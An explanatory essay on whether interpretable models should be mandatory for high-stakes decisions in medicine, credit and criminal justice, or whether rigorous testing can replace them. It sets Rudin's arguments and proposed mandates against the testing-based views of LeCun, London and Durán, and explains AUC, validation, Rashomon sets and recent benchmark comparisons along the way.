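# Whether interpretable models should be mandatory in high-stakes decisions, or whether rigorous testing can take their place

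## The question and the terms used

A predictive model takes facts about a case and estimates something that nobody knows yet, such as whether a defendant will offend again, whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, or whether a borrower will repay. Courts, hospitals, lenders and public agencies use these estimates when they make decisions about people. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) traces hand-made point scores back to a parole scorecard of 1928, which counted being a "recent immigrant" as a risk. Anyone could read that scorecard and object to it, but many current models are too large to read or belong to companies that keep them secret.

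A court, hospital or regulator deciding whether to allow such a model can require that people be able to understand it, or require evidence that it works.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that people should not use a black box (a model whose workings people cannot follow) to make a high-stakes decision where an interpretable model performs equally well. She argues mainly that people can find the mistakes in a model they can follow, whereas an explanation added to a black box afterwards may be wrong. Others argue that careful testing can justify relying on a model that nobody understands. They point to medicine, where doctors prescribed some drugs successfully for decades before anyone knew how they worked.

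A regulator can combine the two approaches by testing every candidate model and choosing the interpretable one when the results are equal. The choice is harder when the opaque model tests better, or when people disagree about what the tests show.

### How a model learns, and how people test it

A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month of being sent home. It has records of 1,000 past patients, showing their age, their emergency admissions in the previous year, whether they lived alone, and whether they came back. An analyst sets aside 300 records at random and uses the other 700 to train a program. During training, the program tries different numbers of points for each fact and keeps the combination that best separates the patients who returned from those who did not. It might settle on two points for each earlier emergency admission, one for living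 alone, and one for being over 80. The analyst then runs a held-out test by scoring the 300 patients whose records were not used in training and comparing the scores with whether they returned.

Setting records aside helps detect overfitting, which happens when a program has enough freedom to fit chance patterns in its training data that do not recur. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used data on 20,207 trauma patients to predict death from 14 inputs, ten of which were pure noise. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, and measured performance by AUC (explained below), on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model built on all the patients scored 0.815, while models built on small samples and tested on those same samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under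 1. Testing a model on the patients it learned from can therefore greatly overstate its performance. Logistic regression is about as simple as these models get, so a readable model needs testing as much as any other.

The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose five of the hospital's held-out patients score 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the patients who scored 5 and 3 came back. Pairing each of these two with each of the other three gives six pairs. The model ranks the returning patient higher in every pair except one, where the patient who scored 3 came back and the patient who scored 4 did not. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

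The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether the estimated risks are the right size. If the hospital halved every patient's estimated risk, the AUC would stay the same, but the hospital would plan for half as many returns as it would actually get.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The black box therefore orders 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand, which the paper treats as a real loss of performance due to interpretability. Whether the two models count as having "equal performance" under a rule that uses that term depends on how much harm a wrongly ordered pair does to someone, and on whether the gap would persist in a different set of patients.

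### From a held-out test to a trial

The 300 patients in the invented test came from the same hospital and the same years as the 700, so both groups shared any peculiarities of that hospital.

One danger is confounding, in which a third factor creates a misleading link between an input and an outcome. Rudin recounts how researchers found that their neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations, was picking up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which described the type of x-ray machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the label can go along with disease. Held-out images from the same hospital carry the same label, so the network does well on them for the same reason. Rudin uses this case to argue for readable models, but testing on images from a hospital that uses portable machines differently might also have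 exposed the fault.

The other danger is distribution shift, which happens when the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. New x-ray equipment can cause it. Collins and colleagues give the example of surgery, where better techniques mean that more patients survive, so a model fitted to older records is no longer well calibrated. Using a model can also cause the shift, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. If the invented hospital sends a nurse to every patient with four points or more, and the visits work, those patients stop coming back and their high scores start to look like errors.

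The next step up in guarding against both dangers is external validation, which tests a model on data from places, times or people not used to build it. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had done this. In studies that reported both internal and external results, the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data. That is several times the 0.017 difference between the black box and the additive model above. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that a change of hospital can matter more than the choice between an opaque model and a readable one.

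A model's performance does not always fall when it is tested in a new place. Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, using 74,944 cases from nine regions of the United Kingdom. Its developers repeatedly built it on eight regions and tested it on the ninth, and the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. This is a good result, though all nine regions shared one health service and one epidemic.

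All of these tests can use old records. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 paper on choosing heart drugs, proposes that a finished model should next run silently in the clinic. The model makes predictions for current patients, nobody treating them sees the output, and researchers compare the predictions with what happens. A silent run reveals practical problems that don't show up in tidy old records, such as missing measurements, delays, and patients unlike any in the training data.

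The next step is a randomised trial. Researchers assign patients by chance to care guided by the model or to ordinary care, and compare how the two groups fare. This tests whether using the model helps patients, as well as whether it predicts accurately. The invented hospital could predict every return correctly and still help no one if its nurses had nothing useful to offer the patients with high scores. The last step is to monitor the model in use, because patients and treatments go on changing after a trial ends. Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated" because performance varies with time and place, and no study can prove a model valid for good.

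The order only roughly reflects strength of evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review that sorts such studies by what each can support, warns against treating its scheme as a formal ranking. That seems right, because a trial in one hospital doesn't establish what would happen in another. Monitoring usually has no comparison group, so it can show that a model's accuracy has fallen but not whether the model ever helped.

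Most medical models never reach the more demanding of these tests. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, another 2026 review, recorded external or multicentre validation in 5.5% of the records it charted and randomised evaluation in 5.8%. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* cites a larger count of 4,667 medical AI studies, of which 2.4% were randomised trials. These percentages describe published research, much of which was never intended for clinical use. In this report, a testing regime means rules that admit a system based on its measured performance, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Such a regime would reject nearly all of these models if it required randomised trials, but it would admit models like the x-ray network if it required only held-out tests.

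### Black boxes, interpretable models and explanations

Rudin separates two kinds of black box: models too complicated for any person to comprehend, and proprietary models, which might be quite simple if their owners published them. The distinction matters for remedies. Outsiders can see which inputs a complicated but public model uses, take it apart and experiment on it. They may not be able to submit a case to a secret model and see the answer, but a court order or a purchasing contract could quickly end the secrecy. Secrecy can also encourage complexity. Rudin notes that customers and rivals can easily reconstruct a very simple secret model from its outputs, which gives its owner a reason to make it complicated.

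An interpretable model is one whose makers have restricted its form so that people can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin treats interpretability as a spectrum. The hospital's scorecard is at the transparent end, because a reader can see how all the inputs act together. A large model with a single restriction, for example that the estimated risk may never fall as the number of earlier admissions rises, would be near the other end. What makes a model interpretable also depends on the kind of data. A short list of inputs suits data in tables, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. It doesn't help with images, because a short list of pixels would mean nothing. For images, Rudin favours models that compare parts of a picture with typical examples.

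*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines an interpretable model as one that developers and experts in the field can understand directly. A defendant or a patient is usually neither a developer nor an expert, so a model could meet that definition even if the person it affects cannot understand it.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The hospital's scorecard doesn't need one, because its points show how the score is calculated. Suppose the hospital replaces the scorecard with a commercial black box and asks a consultant to explain it. The consultant runs a few thousand patients through it and fits a short rule to the results, namely that patients with two or more emergency admissions are high risk. The rule agrees with the black box nine times in ten. But the black box might not use admissions at all. It might use the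 length of the medication list, which tends to be long for people who are often in hospital. The consultant's rule would then predict the output fairly well but misdescribe the calculation. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes.

Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, is more tolerant of explanations given after the fact. A diagnostic model that points a doctor to similar past cases may be useful even if it shows nothing about how it works, and people explain their own decisions in much the same way. He also warns that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy an audience may produce, deliberately or not, explanations that are plausible but misleading.

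### What a mandate would have to mean by "interpretable"

Lipton's larger complaint is that researchers use the word "interpretable" for several different properties and seldom fix which one they mean. He distinguishes three forms of transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person could take the inputs and the model and work through every step to the output in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, each weight and each calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp.
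- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it always arrives at a single best solution.

Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, have a reputation for being interpretable, and they deserve it on the last of these counts. But nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs, and the weights stop being intuitive once engineers have heavily transformed the inputs to raise accuracy. Even plain weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower flu risk, depending on whether the model's other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. In a later essay, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton asks whether a linear model is interpretable. He answers yes if the word means simple, maybe if it means able to supply a verbal explanation, and "decidedly not" if it means showing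 what in the world the prediction depends on. He adds that the answers are nearly reversed for a human decision-maker.

Simulatability can mean that a person can follow a single decision or that a person can survey the whole model. A decision tree with twelve yes-or-no questions per patient can have 4,096 different endpoints. A patient could follow her own path through it in a minute, but no regulator could survey the whole tree. Such a tree is fine if a rule is meant to let people contest decisions about themselves, but it may not be if the rule is meant to let an inspector find faults before anyone gets hurt.

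The definition of "interpretable" therefore determines which models a mandate allows. A rule that required simulatability would allow the hospital's scorecard and exclude a linear model with 3,000 inputs. A rule that required decomposability would allow both, as long as each input meant something. If post-hoc explanations counted, hardly any model would fail, and a vendor free to choose the definition would choose that one. Rudin agrees that no single definition can serve every field and would define the term separately in each. This is reasonable as science, but someone in each field would have to write the definition before Rudin's mandate could apply there.

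### Where "high stakes" begins

Rudin describes high-stakes uses as those that "deeply impact human lives", and her examples come mostly from health care and criminal justice. A rule needs a more precise definition. The United States government has tried to write one for its own agencies, and Kupor (2026), the director of the federal personnel office, sets it out in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the listed interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, insurance, education and employment, government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

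The list covers most of what anyone would call high stakes. The difficult term is "principal basis". Kupor discusses software that screens résumés against a job's minimum qualifications. He considers the use generally not high-impact if the software summarises the application and an official then reads the documents and reaches an independent conclusion. If the official merely approves the output, the use is high-impact, and the agency must apply minimum risk-management practices or obtain a waiver. The software and the applicant can be the same in both cases. Kupor says that a nominal review does not count and that the record must show the official's own judgement. But an official who has read the summary first can write a justification that cites all the right documents, and an outsider will struggle to tell how much independent thought went into it.

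A rule that applied only to high-stakes decisions, whether it required interpretable models or stricter testing, would give agencies and vendors a reason to describe their models as merely advisory. That description would often be formally correct, since a judge can depart from a risk score and a doctor can ignore an alert. The rule might therefore leave out many of the uses that started the debate.

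## Rudin's proposed mandate for interpretable models

Rudin begins with accuracy, because a rule against black boxes would be hard to defend if they predicted much better than models people can read. She calls it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of previous arrests. On such data, she argues, logistic regression or a short list of rules usually does about as well as more complicated methods, such as neural networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and boosted trees (which add up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones). Tuning the settings of one method often changes the score more than switching methods does.

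Rudin blames the contrary belief partly on publishing. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers choose datasets on which a new method does well and tune the competing methods less carefully.

Rudin's view came from working on New York's power grid. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) describes a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions from records that went back to the nineteenth century. Boosted trees did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could understand the logistic regression model, and their comments exposed faults in the data. Her team corrected these, and predictions improved. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset can't show this kind of gain. This is only one project, described by the person who led it, but similar gains are plausible wherever the data are messy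 and someone who knows the subject is available to help.

### What explanations leave out

Developers of black boxes often offer to explain them instead. Rudin replies that no explanation simpler than its black box can be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives 100 in every 1,000 patients a wrong account of their own result, and none of those patients can tell that theirs is wrong. More patients could be given the wrong reasons, as with the consultant's rule about emergency admissions.

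Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanation of a black box and therefore cannot trust the black box itself. The second step goes too far, because a black box that predicts well on new patients still does so when its explanation is poor. Her argument does show that an explanation is a poor way to check an individual decision.

Explanations can also contain too little information to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a network relied on. Rudin shows two maps for a single photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A developer who displayed only the map for the correct label would make the network seem more sensible than it is. In slides from 2021, Rudin says explaining a black box "gives it unnecessary authority".

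Another common form of explanation is the counterfactual, such as telling a rejected borrower that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt. Rudin objects that several changes might have been enough, and the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for this borrower. Interpretable models have a related weakness. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) points out in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* that even a transparent model shows only correlations. If paying off debt would also change the borrower's savings, changing only the debt figure in the model gives the wrong forecast.

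### Outside information, errors and profit

People who make high-stakes decisions usually have information that the model lacks. A judge, for example, may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. If she can see how a risk score is calculated, she can check whether it already includes the seriousness of the crime, and adjust. With a black box she can't tell, so she may count the seriousness twice or not at all.

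Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts, needs more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three. A readable model with 130 inputs would attract as many typing errors, so this is an argument against long forms more than against opacity. But someone checking the readable model would be more likely to notice that an error had changed the result. Rudin argues that adding an explanation to a black box makes troubleshooting even harder, because there are then two models to debug.

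Her last complaint is about incentives. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but it would struggle to sell three rules that fit on an index card. If the model is wrong, a prisoner may serve extra years while the company loses nothing. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality estimates from the company BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's proprietary model rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Rudin says the public will never find out why the model was wrong. She expects companies to keep selling such models unless policy changes.

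### The two proposals

Rudin proposes two possible rules. The first is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" when an interpretable model exists "with the same level of performance". The second would require organisations that introduce black boxes to "report the accuracy of interpretable modeling methods" on the same task.

The conditional mandate would still let a hospital buy a black box that beat every interpretable model, and it would not affect low-stakes uses such as film recommendations. Rudin thinks it would at least stop companies from selling black-box recidivism models, and possibly black-box credit scores. She suggests treating the sale of a black box as a form of false advertising if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. But she concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could reduce industry's participation where machine learning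 might benefit society. She proposes making up for developers' lost income by paying them a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

Under the reporting duty, the buyer still chooses, but would at least see what the black box adds. The seller would have to try interpretable methods, and Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to make the seller do so properly.

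Rudin later took a firmer position. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call for interpretable models "by default" for many high-stakes decisions. For recidivism, they think it is enough to justify this default that outcomes are hard to predict and that interpretable models have done well on similar problems. They allow exceptions where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason for the decision, and where there is "no practical way" to build an interpretable model. Few real models will meet the first condition, but the last exception could apply widely, depending on how hard developers must first try to build an interpretable model.

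### Why an accurate simple model might exist

The world may be too complex for a short model to describe, but Rudin expects one to work because there are often many good models. Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, observed that many different models may fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

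Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a formal definition. Take a family of models F, a loss L that measures how badly a model fits the training data, and a small margin θ. If f* is the model in the family with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is:

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Suppose the loss is the share of cases a model gets wrong, the best model gets 20% wrong, and the margin is one percentage point. The Rashomon set then contains every model in the family that gets at most 21% wrong.

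An artificial example in the paper shows why the size of the set of good models matters. If 1% of a family of 100,000 models are good, a random pick of 526 has an over 99% chance of including at least one good model. If only 0.1% are good, it takes a pick of 5,156 to give the same assurance. The randomly picked models stand for the simple ones, so the more good models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple.

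Real simple models aren't a random sample, so the full argument relies instead on how close they are to other models. The models are like points on a map, where similar models are near each other and the simple ones are towns. If every point is within a mile of a town, any circle with a one-mile radius contains a town, because its centre is within a mile of one. So if the good models fill a circle at least that large, a simple model is among them.

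The argument therefore assumes that simple models can closely imitate the complicated ones, that models close to each other have similar losses, and that the Rashomon set is large. Semenova and colleagues admit that nobody can check the most important assumption, because it concerns performance on cases not yet seen. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers the rule of thumb that the set is probably large if several very different algorithms score about the same. Even if the set is large, "simpler" in the theorems means only that the model comes from a smaller or less complex family. A defendant couldn't follow a polynomial of degree five, even though it is simpler than one of degree nine.

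Rudin and her co-authors think large Rashomon sets come from noise, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes complicated models overfit, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well. The proofs cover particular cases. For example, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves that adding noise to the inputs enlarges the share of good models in ridge regression, a type of linear model.

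Rudin holds that simple models can match black boxes but cannot explain them faithfully. This apparent inconsistency arises because the two tasks differ in noise. Whether a borrower repays is noisy, and a simple model may predict that as well as a black box does. A black box always gives the same output for the same input, so a simple model built to imitate it must fit a complicated pattern with no noise. The Rashomon set can be tiny in such cases, and Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

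In her 2025 paper, Rudin limits the claim in the same way. Image recognition isn't noisy, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and complicated neural networks dominate it, as they do language. She says such networks have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Newer models for tabular data are a test of this strong prediction.

### What recent comparisons show

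The best-known interpretable competitor is the explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research. It is an additive model of the kind described earlier, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces the AUCs below, which include results for XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable boosting machine |
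|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The interpretable model ties or leads on all three, but these figures come from the documentation of the software package that supplies it. When Liyanage and Thayasivam trained it themselves, they got 0.929, 0.887 and 0.983, which puts it slightly behind logistic regression on heart disease. Scores on that dataset vary too much between runs to rank the models reliably. The interpretable model appears to keep up with XGBoost on these tasks, although the additive model in the earlier comparison trailed its black box by 0.017.

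XGBoost is no longer the best black box for tables. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained on large numbers of artificial datasets, so it can make predictions on a new table without training from scratch. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes its processing as opaque, although it found some readable structure inside. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares the two models on 49 datasets and reports average scores of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a difference of 0.026 (95% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.047). TabPFN also stayed ahead on average under eight deliberate alterations of the data, though in one case the confidence interval included zero.

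Credit is a more direct test, because Rudin and colleagues name loan default as a noisy problem where they would expect complicated models to have no advantage. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, another form of boosted trees, on 13 of 14 default datasets. That count doesn't show how large the differences were, and both comparisons set one black box against another, so an additive model might have matched TabPFN on some of the datasets. Still, the consistency of the wins is some evidence against the claim that all good methods perform alike on noisy data, and matching XGBoost no longer shows that an interpretable model performs as well as the best black box. These black boxes are also improving quickly. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report on the next version, gives it a rating of 2293 against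 1788 for TabPFN-3, on a scale borrowed from chess.

These tests mostly compare models on data similar to their training data. In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that simple models hold up better when conditions change. On LendingClub loans, a neural network started with an AUC of 0.720 and lost 0.039 on later loans. Boosted trees lost 0.020, while a logistic regression with eight inputs gained 0.020. In intensive care, a neural network predicting deaths fell from 0.954 to 0.760 on later patients, while a logistic regression went from 0.733 to 0.739, with a dip to 0.716 in between.

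Lukas counts the intensive-care result as a win for simplicity because he judges the models by how far their scores fell. A hospital would care more about the scores themselves, and the network's worst, 0.740, was still slightly above the logistic regression's best. The network's initial 0.954 was also a training score, so some of its fall is probably ordinary overfitting rather than the effect of changing conditions. Still, the study shows that a high initial score can greatly exaggerate a black box's advantage, which here shrank from 0.221 to 0.021. Whoever drafts the mandate would have to decide whether regulators should treat the remaining 0.021 as a real difference.

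### What counts as equal, and who has to look

Suppose a black box gets 80% of 1,000 test cases right and an interpretable model gets 79%, a gap of ten cases. Suppose also that only the black box is right in 55 cases and only the interpretable model is right in 45. If the two were equally accurate, each of those 100 cases would be like a coin toss, and 100 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time. The test therefore doesn't show that either model is more accurate.

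With 100,000 cases and the same percentages, only the black box is right in 5,500 cases and only the interpretable model is right in 4,500. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the black box is more accurate. If the interpretable model is used instead, 5,500 people lose a correct prediction and 4,500 gain one, so the choice affects 10,000 people and adds 1,000 wrong decisions.

The effect of a mandate that said only "equal performance" would therefore depend on the size of the test. A small test would favour the interpretable model if the law treated models as equal until someone proved a difference, and the black box if it treated them as different until someone proved them equal. In the first case, a company selling a black box would pay for a very large test. A better rule would fix a margin in advance and require evidence that the interpretable model falls short by no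 more than that. In the large test, the two models would count as equal under a margin of two percentage points, despite the 1,000 extra errors, but not under a margin of half a point. Someone would have to defend the chosen margin to the people it disadvantages, and the right margin for a cancer test is unlikely to suit a parole decision.

Rudin's own methods involve a similar choice. Her optimisation problem for rule lists and trees minimises the share of training cases a model gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each rule or branch. Even when an algorithm finds the best possible solution, a person must first set λ, and so decide how much training accuracy to give up for a shorter model. Setting λ at 0.01 means accepting up to one more error per hundred training cases to remove one rule.

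The mandate also applies only if an interpretable model that performs equally well "exists", so somebody has to look for one. A seller can show that it tried and failed, but that doesn't prove none exists, and the seller has a strong incentive not to try hard. Rudin and colleagues recommend measuring how well black boxes do on the task and then trying to match that score with modern interpretable methods. The computing is quick for a modest dataset. On one credit dataset, their software built a seven-leaf decision tree in 8.1 seconds and an additive model in 3.15 seconds. Expert time costs more, because somebody has to choose meaningful inputs and decide what "interpretable" means in the field. Rudin argues that this work costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. That may be true for society as a whole, but by her own account the seller doesn't bear the cost of the flaws.

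It would make more sense for a regulator or a large public buyer to commission the search from someone with no stake in the result, and to withhold the test cases from both sides. Rudin's lump sum could pay for it. The reporting duty has a milder form of the same weakness. Outsiders can criticise a weak baseline only if they can get the data to build a better one, and medical and criminal records are rarely public. Still, the duty is much easier to put into law because it doesn't require anyone to define "equal".

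### The human surgeon and the robot

Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin discuss a thought experiment in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019). A speaker at a machine-learning conference asked the audience to imagine they needed a tumour removed. They could choose a human surgeon, who would explain everything about the operation but had a 15% chance of killing them, or a robot, which had a 2% chance of failure but would not answer questions. Nearly everyone chose the robot.

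Rudin and Radin reply that this is a false choice, because nobody had shown that the robot needed to be a black box or that it would operate less well if it could explain itself. A robot that could communicate might do better, for instance by learning that a patient had a clotting disorder. They also ask which patients the two death rates came from. Rudin makes the same complaint more generally in her 2021 slides, where she says that people who use a black box assume that the reported accuracy holds for the population they care about, and that AI cannot explain itself without becoming less accurate.

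The reply works when an equally good interpretable robot exists or could reasonably be built. It doesn't help a patient who needs the operation this week and has only the two options. The conditional mandate wouldn't stop her from choosing the robot, because death rates of 15% and 2% are not the same level of performance. Her best question would be where those rates came from, and she would need to ask it even if the robot could explain its decisions.

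## The case for testing instead of understanding

At the end of 2017, NeurIPS (then called NIPS), the largest machine learning conference, held a debate on whether models need to be interpretable (NeurIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that they don't. By one viewer's account, he said that testing is what matters in the end, and he compared models with drugs. Drug trials go in stages, starting with animals, and researchers stop them if too many patients die. Caruana, a researcher at Microsoft, replied that faults in the testing show up only when people can read the model, and gave the example of a pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

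Even careful testing may miss a misleading link, because a test in a second hospital exposes one only if that hospital differs in the relevant way. If every hospital gives one group of patients the same extra care, a model that mistakes the effect of that care for good health will pass the test in all of them. A trial in which the model decided who got the extra care would probably expose the fault, but only after patients had come to harm. Someone reading the model might notice the fault beforehand, if they knew enough medicine to find it odd.

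At the same conference, Ali Rahimi compared his field to alchemy because nobody could say why many of its methods worked. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that, in the history of technology, working devices have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. This is a good defence of using methods that nobody fully understands, but Caruana was asking what one particular model had learned, and an engineer can examine that without a general theory of why the method works.

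David Bau, then a doctoral student, objected in *In Code We Trust?* (2017) that no test can be thorough. A model with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs could meet 2^1000 different cases, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Testers can still estimate the average error rate without trying every case. If they draw 10,000 cases at random and the model gets 5% wrong, its true error rate is very probably within half a percentage point of 5%, however many cases are possible. But a fault that affects one case in 50,000 has about an 82% chance of not appearing in that sample.

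Bau also points out that a sample describes future cases only if the world stays the same. He thinks people developed law, science and construction standards partly to deal with situations nobody had tried before, and he wants code to follow rules that people can use in the same way. A readable rule lets people predict what a model will do in a strange case, but they would still need other knowledge to tell whether that output was right.

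### London's argument from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a fuller case for testing in 2019. He argues that doctors know far less about why their treatments work than engineers know about why bridges stand. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam because engineers know nearly all the causes that keep it standing. People tend to expect similar explanations from doctors, and therefore from any program that advises doctors. But doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works. London also cites Aristotle, who observed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only a theory.

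Medical theories also have a poor record. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although somebody had a reason to expect each of them to work. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

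These cases show the danger of accepting a plausible explanation instead of running a trial. A hospital that trusted a scorecard because its points looked sensible would be making the same mistake as the surgeons. But the cases are not evidence against an interpretable model that has passed the same tests as an opaque one.

London adds that doctors' judgement is also opaque. Their patients often differ from trial participants, so doctors adjust for age or other illnesses. They may not know what information they are drawing on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, responds to a similar comparison by noting that a human expert can be questioned about a change of mind, and that a model can affect millions of decisions at once. The expert's answers may be rationalisations, as London says of human explanations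 generally, but questioning can still bring out a fact the doctor missed.

London concludes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, and an opaque model finds 900 of them while an interpretable one finds 870. Choosing the interpretable model would leave 30 more people undiagnosed, and someone would have to identify the benefits that justify this.

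Rudin's conditional mandate wouldn't require that choice, because the two models don't perform equally well. London and Rudin therefore disagree less than their language suggests. When the scores are close, though, London doubts that readability is worth much, because these models learn associations and not causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. Knowing this doesn't tell a doctor how to keep the patient well, and an overconfident reader might act on it anyway. But Rudin's point about finding mistakes still holds, because someone who sees the link can ask which patients doctors test for cocaine and whether other hospitals test the same ones.

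### What London would require

London doesn't think a high score on old records is enough. His regime for medical models has five steps:

1. The developer names the decision the model is for, much as a drug's licence names the conditions it treats. Regulators discourage likely uses that nobody has tested.
2. Researchers test the model on several data sets that reflect the variety of places where it will work.
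3. They look for the conditions under which its accuracy breaks down.
4. Before clinics adopt it, a prospective trial compares it with standard care, using outcomes that matter to patients. Where people already do the same task, researchers compare their accuracy with the model's.
5. After adoption, auditors keep reassessing its accuracy as clinical practice changes.

The first step excludes more than it might seem to, because the invented hospital's records show only which patients came back after the care they received, not what would have happened with less care. The hospital could use its score to choose which patients a nurse should visit, if a trial supported that, but using the score to decide who could safely go home early would need separate evidence. London's third step might show, for example, that the score fails for patients who have just moved to the area and have no earlier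 admissions on file.

Few current models would pass the fourth step, because randomised trials of medical AI are rare. London's argument therefore supports far fewer black boxes than people who quote it may suppose. A vendor who mentions aspirin but offers only a held-out test hasn't met his standard. Trials are also slower and more expensive than searching for a readable model. Under London's regime, a regulator could ask for that search as well, and it would make sense to do it before enrolling patients.

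### Reliability as a reason to believe

Philosophers have developed a more general form of this argument. People believe what they see without knowing how the retina works, and a theory called reliabilism holds that they are justified because eyesight usually gets things right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied the theory to computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow. Their "computational reliabilism" draws on four sources of trust:

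- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program does what its makers intended and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which examines whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and failed implementations
- the knowledge of the experts involved

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, by which he means that it tends to get cases right across the situations in which people use it, not only that it has a good past record.

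Durán denies that a good test score alone can establish this tendency. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, although AUC measures ranking. To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still thinks nobody would be justified in calling a person a criminal on this evidence, because what counts as crime depends on law and social conditions that can't be seen in a face.

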